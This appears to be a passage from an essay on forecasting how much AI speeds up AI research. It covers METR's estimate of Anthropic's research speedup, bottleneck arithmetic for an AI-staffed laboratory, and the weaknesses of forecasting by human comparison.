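METR worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026 to measure how much AI was speeding up research there. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the speedup to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Because the range extends well below 2, Anthropic may not have seen a sustained doubling of its research pace.

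In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's speedup is different from a company's. But a 12-fold speedup on some tasks could be consistent with a much smaller one for the whole company. If AI made some tasks 12 times faster and the company only twice as fast, those tasks originally took a little over half of the time. Even if AI did them instantly, the company would go only 2.2 times as fast, because the other tasks would take as long as before.

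In a laboratory staffed by AI, most of the other work would speed up too, and the overall speedup would depend on the work that didn't. If running experiments took 20% of the original time and could not be shortened, the laboratory could advance at most five times as fast. If it took 5%, the limit would be 20 times. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which many years of progress take months. Five years of progress in six months would be a tenfold speedup, which is possible only if work that can't be sped up took no more than a tenth of the original time.

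Nobody outside the companies knows the real share. METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing or data would be a major limit over the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in this, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful. The share could also change, because better researchers might learn more with fewer chips by choosing better experiments.

Copies can also pool what they learn and work through the night, which speeds up the laboratory, though their shared blind spots slow it down. Weak judgment might slow it most. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The laboratory in the question would need AI to decide what to study, whereas Anthropic's researchers still mostly use it as an assistant.

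After these corrections, a speedup of three to ten times is easier to defend than one in the thousands, provided AI's judgment becomes about as good as the researchers'. That range is still rough. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, which is at or below the bottom of METR's range.

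### Where the procedure fails

The procedure is weakest when nobody has a record of how well the comparison predicts. The laboratory question is close to this case, because METR measured people with AI assistants and the question is about AI without people. A forecaster can still identify the bridging assumption and list the differences, but can't tell whether the corrected number is off by a factor of 2 or 20, and careful reasoning may make the estimate look more reliable than it is. A better approach is to forecast something smaller that will soon have an answer, such as METR's next estimate for the same company, and see how far off that forecast was. Without any record, the human comparison can suggest what might happen but is a poor basis for predicting when.

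A record can also go out of date. AI's 3% score on ARC-AGI-2 in May 2025 was measured correctly, but anyone still judging AI by it 16 months later would have been badly wrong. The older the models in the record, the less a forecaster should rely on it.

The list of differences includes only those that people know about. Someone in 2010 comparing a future AI with a mathematician would hardly have thought to list that the AI might not see individual letters. People assume by default that the AI is like a human wherever they don't know of a difference, so even a careful list probably leaves the imagined machine too much like a person.

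People can also steer the steps towards an answer they already like, for instance by wording the bridging assumption so that it sounds obvious. Green and Armstrong faced a similar problem when describing each conflict to their experts. They recommend getting advice on the description from unbiased experts or from experts with opposing biases. For a forecast about AI, someone who expects very fast progress and someone who expects little could agree on the wording of steps 1 and 3 before either makes an estimate.

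Nobody has tested these eight steps together. Some evidence supports listing analogies and using a fixed rule, but none of it comes from forecasts about AI. A test would not take much of the forecasters' time, as Green and Armstrong's experts took about half an hour when they worked alone. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters to use the steps or their own judgment, ask both groups to predict an unreleased model's results on a range of tasks, and compare their errors after the release.
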